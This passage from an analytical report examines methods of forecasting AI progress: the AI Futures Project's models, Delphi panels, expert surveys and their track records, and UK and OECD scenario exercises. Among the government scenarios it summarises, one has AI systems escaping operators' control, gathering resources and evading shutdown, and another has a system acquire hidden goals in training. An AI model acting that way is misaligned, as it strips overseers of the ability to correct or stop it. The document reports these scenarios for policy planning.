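The target has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift has a large effect, particularly when it is close to 1, so it is important to measure.

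METR tried to measure the uplift and found it to be between 1.04 and 1.2. The difference between those two figures alone moves the date by a year. METR thought both were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers also now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long a task takes. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo's figure of 2, which falls between these results, is his own judgement.

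The doubling time has a weaker basis. Surveys of Anthropic employees put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later. AI's contribution, measured as uplift above 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling roughly every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

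Lifland and colleagues accept that the employees probably exaggerate AI's contribution, but argue that this distorts the estimated growth rate only if the exaggeration is getting worse. This holds if they overstate it by the same proportion each time. However, two data points collected in different ways are weak evidence for an exponential trend. The earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean.

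One advantage of the uplift method is that its forecasts depend less on the shape of the curve. A time horizon must double ten times to grow from two hours to a working year. That takes 40 months if every doubling takes four months, but 26 if each doubling after the first is 10% shorter than the last, a difference of 14 months. Kokotajlo's 4.25 doublings of uplift take 21 months at a constant rate and 18 with the same shrinkage, a difference of three months.

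### Revenue, and what the authors had to guess

The revenue method relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project extrapolates that relationship to the revenue it thinks a company would have on reaching the Automated Coder milestone.

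Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power it devotes to customers. The authors expect growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. They must also guess, without any precedent, how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. If that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by a year when revenue grows tenfold annually and by 17 months when it grows fivefold.

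Across the whole model, measurements describe where AI is now and how fast it has been moving, while the finishing lines are guesses:

| Input | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's tests, interpreted by each author | 4 to 4.5 months |
| Horizon needed for the Automated Coder | Guess | 1 year at 80% success (Kokotajlo) |
| Coding uplift today | One study and staff surveys, far apart | 2 (Kokotajlo) |
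| Uplift at the Automated Coder | Guess in the simple version, a result of other settings in the full one | 20 or 32 |
| Past growth of revenue with capability | Company revenue and test scores | Tenfold per 15 index points |
| Revenue at the Automated Coder | Guess | Varies by author |
| Rate at which AI research taste improves | Judgement, informed by one early evaluation | 2.3 (Lifland), 2.69 (Halstead), 3 (Kokotajlo) |

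Research taste is the least settled of these, and the later stages of the model depend on it. Lifland raised his rate from 2.1 after seeing preliminary results that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Kokotajlo's rate was already higher, and he did not change it.

### Whether agreement between methods adds confidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave him roughly the same date. He had chosen the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would produce, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

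He has a point, since the three finishing lines are in different units (hours of work, a speed-up factor and dollars), and a forecaster with no coherent picture of the future would probably have produced three scattered dates. But a coherent picture can still be wrong. Someone who already feels that the Automated Coder is a year or two away will find an uplift of 20 a more natural target than 200, even without doing any arithmetic. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results beforehand, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

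The three methods also overlap. Each one determines only how capable an Automated Coder has to be, and all of them use the same projection of chips, algorithms and AI's contribution to research to estimate when AI will be that capable. An error in that projection would move all three dates together, so they would still agree. Kokotajlo's confidence increased only slightly, which is about what this evidence supports. The agreement would be stronger evidence if outsiders had set the three capability thresholds independently.

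### Allowances for error

The forecasters adjust the model's results before adopting them. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and by August 2026 he thought that his 2030 median for the superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028. He made a smaller adjustment to the new model's dates because the group had tested it more thoroughly. He also worried about the model's assumption that the supply of training data improves in step with algorithms, since progress would be slower if synthetic data proved hard to rely on.

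Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and published 60% and 80% instead, partly because AIs might write excellent code but still have judgement too unreliable, or be too poorly aligned with what their users want, for a company to do without its engineers. Kokotajlo adjusted very little, moving his date only one month earlier because events had been following *AI 2027* at roughly three-quarters of its speed.

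These corrections are reasonable, but they add more judgements to a model that already contains many. The August update gave an example of the errors Lifland had in mind. The model had counted the current pace of progress as the work of humans alone, although AI was already contributing noticeably, and this made its predicted dates too early.

All the dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group adopted this condition explicitly only in August 2026. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for political delays, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. The condition simplifies the forecasts, but readers who want to know what will actually happen have to account for political delays themselves. If there is a 20% chance that governments or companies halt progress before November 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% probability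 for that month falls to 40%.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. The update also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

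Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress due to AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up into roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because extra labour does not supply extra chips.

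The model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The agreement between the three methods in August had not indicated that this would happen either.

The authors then filtered the simulated futures, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the predictions slower. Filtering is a standard way to incorporate new evidence, but it works best when that evidence was likely under the model. Here, the remaining runs were rare and had unusual settings, and the problem may be the model's structure, which filtering cannot fix. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

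They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. Staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. These methods are all easier to follow than the filtered model and give later dates than it does.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines already expect. They doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that outperforms experts at everything, because the second kind may need data that researchers can only collect slowly in other fields. In the AI Futures Model, this step is just a later milestone on the same scale. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic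 had sped up partly by running more experiments on more chips. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be a factor of 1.4.

Davidson took a middle position, considering the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

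Outsiders cannot check the speed-up estimate, the central number here. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Rerunning the AI Futures Model with a speed-up of 1.4 or 1.7 changes the date it predicts, but readers cannot see the data that would show which value is right.

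## Asking experts: surveys, interviews and repeated panels

Even a detailed model of AI progress depends on numbers that nobody has measured, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. At the AI Futures Project, a few forecasters estimate these numbers using their own judgement. Other researchers have asked dozens or thousands of experts about the future of AI and pooled their answers.

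### How the Delphi method works

When experts discuss a question face to face, a persuasive speaker can sway the rest, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. The Delphi method, which RAND developed from the late 1940s, avoids these problems by having experts fill in questionnaires separately. Between rounds, the organisers tell them how the whole group answered and why some members disagreed, then ask again.

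Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe an ambitious early use of it at RAND. They approached about 150 people and heard back from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel's rounds went like this:

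1. Members listed breakthroughs that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the answers down to 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread their probability over a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used this to find the year by which each person gave the event even odds.
3. Where the answers roughly agreed, the organisers announced the consensus and invited objections. For a selection of the other items, they asked again and wanted reasons from anyone whose date was unusually early or late.
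4. They passed the minority's reasons on to everyone and collected final dates.

Gordon and Helmer reported each result as a median and two quartiles. The middle half of the answers falls between the quartiles, so the distance between them measures how much the panel disagreed. For the chemical correction of hereditary defects, the quartiles were 1982 and 2033 at first. They narrowed to 1989 and 2015, then to 1990 and 2010, after the panel considered an objection that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach. Across all the repeated questions, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first.

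Some of that narrowing came from changes in the questions and the panels more than from persuasion. Gordon and Helmer reworded many questions between rounds, and only 15% of the automation panel answered all four questionnaires, while 42% answered just one. The organisers also admitted that the method leaves some social pressure in place, because everyone learns what the majority thinks.

### What the 1964 panel expected of machines

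The automation panel's list of possible developments included computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced this ambiguous item with a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median date was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also passed on a minority view that such a machine was less than 20 years away, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

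No machine could do this by 2000, so about three-quarters of the panel had given even odds of it happening by a date that passed without it. The space panel was no more cautious, and expected a permanent base on the moon by 1984.

The panel agreed unusually closely on when the IQ machine would arrive, but its forecast was wrong. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median date for an event was x years away, the quartiles tended to fall about ⅔x and 5⁄3x years away. For an event 26 years away, that means a 26-year range, from 1981 to 2007. The quartiles for the IQ machine were only 16 years apart. The question was also much narrower than the original one. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth, just as an AI could pass a present-day test without being AGI.

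One of the panellists objected that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, and the objection applies equally to AI timelines. Gordon and Helmer replied that the forecaster needs a value of x for which f(x) = x, where f(x) is the probability of an event once people have read a forecast of x. Suppose an expert gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, but believes that a high published figure would push governments to slow AI development, so that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x. Solving x = 0.6 − 0.2x gives x = 0.5, so the expert can publish 50% and still believe it once people have read it.

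If forecasts instead attract investors and speed up AI, f rises with x and there may be several solutions. Forecasts of 30% and 70% could then each be correct if published. Gordon and Helmer were right that this is not a logical contradiction, but the forecaster is then partly choosing the future as well as predicting it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Delphi panels are small, but surveys can reach thousands of experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

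Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Grace and colleagues had put similar questions to researchers in 2016 and 2022. The combined forecasts reached 50% in these years:

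| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date in the last column should therefore never be later than the one before it, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about those jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the word "task" did not. Respondents also give later dates when they estimate the chance of arrival by a given year than when they name the year in which the chance reaches a given level.

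Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for every task moved 13 years closer. Experts had probably changed their minds, as many people concluded, but the choice between two nearly equivalent questions moves the date five times as far. The 2047 date answers only one of those questions, and people who quote it as the researchers' forecast often don't know about the other.

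The choice of respondents also affects the date. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI, ran a survey that used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. It recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI analysed the answers from the 421 participants. Half expected the milestone by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, only about one participant in seven had more than five years of it. Three-quarters of all participants saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

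The surveys were a year apart, and AI progress during that year may explain some of the 17-year difference. Selection probably explains much of the rest, since people who sign up to forecast AI for a newsletter are likely to have expected rapid progress already. The larger survey has this problem too, because the 85% of researchers who didn't reply may have thought differently from those who did.

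### A panel that keeps answering

If each survey reaches different people, the average answer may change because the respondents changed, not because anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly over three years. The first results, from November 2025, drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also questioned members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events across many subjects.

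LEAP's organisers wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that handles basic research tasks and produces mediocre creative work. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would later say that each scenario was closest to reality. The experts' predictions averaged 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

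This is a clever way to score a loosely worded scenario, because the prediction can be compared with a vote in 2030. But the voters will be the people who made the predictions. They may also find it hard to choose, since each scenario combines abilities that could arrive years apart. If AI outperforms every software engineer in 2030 but still can't write an interesting novel, some panellists will choose the rapid scenario and others the moderate one.

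LEAP's narrower questions avoid this difficulty. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The experts generally expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, and faster progress than the public did.

### The OECD's nine interviews

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics from Europe, Asia, North America and South America for the OECD's scenarios. They included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Eight came from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

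The interviewers asked the experts eight questions. These covered what the experts were most unsure about, the highest performance they expected AI to reach reliably by 2030, how much human involvement that would take, and what AI would still be unable to do. The interviewers also asked how capable the most general system would be, what evidence supported or contradicted these expectations, and whether different abilities would improve together. The last question was when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would outperform people on most relevant capabilities.

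The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, "Progress Continues" and the less ambitious "Progress Slows", in which AI completes well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. None of the questions listed the scenarios as options, so the experts were not simply choosing the middle one.

They had little confidence in these expectations, however, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues published neither probabilities nor individual answers, so nobody will be able to tell which of the nine was right.

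The interviews are more informative about particular abilities. The experts expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and other structured reasoning for which good data exist, but slower progress in robotics and in open-ended or highly social work, where errors compound and success is hard to verify. METR's results from November 2026 fitted this pattern.

The experts disagreed about why AI systems are weak at creativity. Some thought that more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, would produce more original work, while others thought that AI systems as now designed could not produce it. The experts also pointed out that the amount of human supervision in 2030 will be partly a design choice, which extrapolating test scores would not have revealed.

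On software, the middle of the experts' range already looks too slow, since METR's time horizon has overtaken even the OECD's fastest projection.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute has been able to score some older forecasts. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI and other possible threats to humanity. Three years later it checked the questions that had been settled. Four concerned AI, three of them on standard tests and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table shows how likely each group had thought it that AI would do as well as it did by the summer of 2025:

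| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best record on other subjects, underestimated it more. Better language models raised all of these results at once, so the four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

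The AI Digest's volunteers did better on a shorter forecast. According to Epoch AI, their median predictions for the end of 2025 compared with events as follows:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
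| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

The overall FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it.

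For Cybench, some participants were guessing about companies' behaviour as much as about AI. They had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Participants underestimated AI revenue for two reasons. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the correct starting figure, a forecast of tripling would have given $19.2 billion, well below actual revenue. The participants expected machines to surpass them at everything within a few years, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI in the next twelve months.

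Participants also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. By the squared-error score used earlier, the three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The 30% forecast was the furthest off because many participants correctly doubted that AI would devise a truly new kind of threat, but overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

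Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five AI tests, for which forecasters had plenty of past data, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, which is good calibration. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, so forecasters were overconfident about this real-world outcome.

We can't yet conclude that people have become better at forecasting AI since 2022. The AI Digest's participants forecast one year ahead instead of three, and they were enthusiasts in a year when progress roughly matched enthusiasts' expectations. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421, but her January 2026 forecast of time horizons proved too low within weeks.

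### The case for using opinion anyway

Gordon and Helmer argued that governments already plan decades ahead, that such plans inevitably rest on somebody's intuition, and that it is better to collect intuitions carefully than to rely on a casual guess. They did not claim that their panels were reliable. Their argument is still the best one for asking experts. No dataset shows whether a government would halt a dangerous project, or whether a company would trust an AI to choose its research. Someone has to judge, and a panel at least records the judgement and its reasons so that others can criticise them.

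Whether a panel should be large is another matter. Suppose each expert's date for AGI is typically wrong by s years, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The typical error of the average of n experts is then

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If experts' forecasts are typically off by ten years and their errors are unrelated, averaging nine forecasts cuts the error to 3.3 years, and averaging 2,778 cuts it to about ten weeks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, those averages are still off by 7.5 and 7.1 years respectively. Nobody knows the true correlation, but AI experts read the same papers, try the same models and study the same METR chart, so it is surely well above zero. A survey of thousands will therefore look far more authoritative than a survey of a handful but be only slightly more accurate.

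The Delphi method deliberately makes panelists' answers more correlated by showing them what the others said. This helps when someone has a good argument that the others had missed, but the panel converges even when nobody does, as it did on the IQ machine.

A drawback of taking the median is that it ignores how far out an outlier is, and the outlier is sometimes right. A few people in the 2022 tournament may have thought an Olympiad gold medal likely by 2025, but a group figure of 2.3% would not show this. Gordon and Helmer argued in Delphi's defence that it lets a dissenter justify an unusual view before the panel sets it aside. They conceded that they should have pressed harder for those reasons, even if that meant adding another round.

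Averaging also doesn't correct for selection bias. If the organisers recruit from a newsletter, or only from universities, the answers may all be biased in the same direction, and readers can't detect this from their spread. Half of Gordon and Helmer's respondents worked for or advised the institution that ran the survey.

So far, people's accuracy at short-term forecasting has not helped to choose between their dates for AGI. Epoch AI compared the survey participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted results on the five AI tests slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily have been chance. People can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder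 of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, interpret the scores differently, so they would still disagree about AGI even if both predicted the year-end scores accurately.

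## Workshops that produce sets of alternative futures

Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still work out which futures are plausible and what each would be like. In foresight workshops, they help build several contrasting futures that a government can use in planning. Britain is the clearest example, because its Government Office for Science has published its method and produced two sets of futures, in 2023 and 2026.

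### How 32 futures became five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on workshops and reviews in 2023 with more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. The office moved quickly so that the work could inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence.

The office and its experts began by looking for critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but are hard to predict. They listed 27 narrow questions and grouped them into five broader ones: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The office then described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to people's requests. At the high end, it is an early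 form of AGI that can set its own goals and improve itself. The office admitted that limiting each question to two extremes was unrealistic, but did so to keep the number of combinations manageable.

Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To reduce this number, the office used morphological analysis, which means listing all the combinations and removing those whose outcomes cannot occur together. Outcomes can be compared two at a time, without writing all 32 stories. Five factors make ten pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 comparisons. Rejecting any one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 futures, because each of the other three factors could still go either way.

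Take the comparison between capability and access. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because large companies would probably have driven the progress and would control the results. They thought low capability fitted best with open access, because open-source developers could catch up with the large companies once progress slowed. The final scenarios, which the office scored from 1 to 5 on each factor, did not always follow this advice:

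| Capability and access | Did experts single out this pairing as coherent? | Final scenarios (capability, access) |
|---|---|---|
| High, controlled | Yes | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5, 1); AI Disrupts the Workforce (4, 1) |
| Low, open | Yes | None |
| High, open | No | Unpredictable Advanced AI (5, 5) |
| Low, controlled | No | AI Disappoints (1, 1) |

The remaining scenario, AI "Wild West", scored 3 for capability and 5 for access.

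The office meant to reject only combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, so this was not necessarily a mistake. But it shows that a good story can save an unpromising combination from rejection. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers link several narrow systems that need relatively little computing power, with help from people who left the big companies because they fear the concentration of power. That route makes high capability with open access seem coherent, but a team that had not thought of it might have rejected all eight futures with that pairing.

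Other judgements did little to narrow the range of possible futures. The experts said that high capability was compatible with unsafe AI because regulation tends to lag behind, and that low capability was too because people could misuse many different weaker systems that would be hard to regulate. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they suggest only that the experts expected AI to be unsafe at either level of capability.

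Thirteen combinations passed the consistency checks, and the experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, so a likely but dull future could be rejected. The Government Office for Science also left out largely benign futures and any new action by the British government, because it wanted officials to test their policies on difficult cases. All five scenarios were troubling as a result, so they are not evidence that AI will turn out badly.

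The office said that its scenarios were not predictions, but it based all of them on a few predictions that it treated as nearly certain: AI would become more capable over the next few years, a few companies would stay at or close to the frontier, and AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse. It also listed some "wildcards", including superintelligence, that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030.

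### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science published its new set in June 2026, after workshops with 13 departments and other public bodies. It kept the five critical uncertainties, with some changes to their names and contents, and added labour displacement as a sixth. In 2023 it had counted this as part of how widely people use AI, which mixed up the spread of the technology with its effect on jobs. The new scenarios have these scores:

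| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and most people can afford the results. A high displacement score means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them. The scores are approximate, and an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution instead of a 3.

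In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but still struggles with open-ended work. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition limit its use, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread much further, to criminals as well as businesses. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

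Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks, companies use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies use AI to replace staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Even an exact forecast of AI capability in 2030 would therefore not be enough to predict which of these economies to expect.

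In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated research speeds up its development. The United States and China are in an arms race, and during training the leading system has acquired hidden goals that its makers did not intend. This AI is close to the superintelligence that the office treated as an unlikely wildcard in 2023.

The bottom of the scale has risen too. A capability score of 1 now means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026, so none of the five scenarios describes a future in which AI stops improving. The OECD had included such a future four months earlier. The two bodies reached different conclusions about what was still plausible, even though they knew of each other's work. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British set.

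Four of the five new scenarios are reworked versions of old ones, and some of the changes correct earlier reasoning. The 2023 scenario about AI disrupting the workforce scored only 3 for use. The Government Office for Science raised its successor, Transformation Economy, to 5, because AI could displace workers on that scale only if a great many firms adopted it. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge had scored 4 for safety, although it featured a system that might be too general to evaluate fully. Its successor, Take-Off, scores 1. The experts' consistency checks had not prevented either of the original scores.

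The revision also removed a useful possibility by merging Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had the highest capability score but only a 2 for use, into Take-Off. Every new scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office accepts that laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI is very capable, but officials who want to prepare for that will have to write their own scenario.

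### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD team took a simpler approach and varied only the speed of progress. Hobbs and colleagues described AI in 2030 using the OECD's nine capability indicators. Each has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, and "Progress Stalls" leaves them unchanged:

| Capability | Late 2024 and "Progress Stalls" | "Progress Slows" | "Progress Continues" | "Progress Accelerates" |
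|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means the ability of an AI system to check its own reasoning and judge how much it knows.

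In "Progress Stalls", AI handles short, clearly defined tasks but needs detailed instructions and checking. In "Progress Slows", it is a useful assistant for computer work that would take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it can also handle professional projects of about a month, deal with several people and learn on the job to some extent. In "Progress Accelerates", AI pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change, although robots still mostly lag behind people.

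The scores are hypothetical and given only in whole levels, so AI could improve a good deal without moving up a level. The baseline scores are also out of date, almost a year older than the paper's latest evidence.

Hobbs and colleagues support each scenario with a historical comparison. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020. Technologies have followed all four paths, so these examples don't establish which one AI will follow. Airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and the OECD team cannot tell whether AI will meet a similar limit.

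In the four main scenarios, AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. The paper relaxes this assumption by adding two variants to each scenario. "Forgetful AI", for example, is "Progress Continues" with problem solving and memory each a level lower, because developers have not found a good way for AI to keep learning. "Digital-Only AI" has weaker vision and makes no progress with robots. AGI and superintelligence are the two variants of "Progress Accelerates".

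### How the slower scenarios compare with late 2026

"Progress Stalls" can no longer come true as written unless AI gets worse. It describes leading systems in mid-2030 that closely resemble those of 2025, lose track of what they are doing on long tasks and have a software time horizon of four hours, which AI has already far exceeded. AI could still stall, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that it might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. But plans for a plateau should now assume AI at the level of late 2026 or above.

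"Progress Slows" has aged almost as quickly:

| | "Progress Slows" in mid-2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (50% success) | Two days | About a working week |
| Mathematics | Researcher-level structured reasoning | Original proofs of long-standing open problems |
| Supervision | People define tasks and review important decisions | None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met its standard |
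| Learning after deployment | Relatively weak | No natural way to learn continually from experience, according to the Government Office for Science in June |
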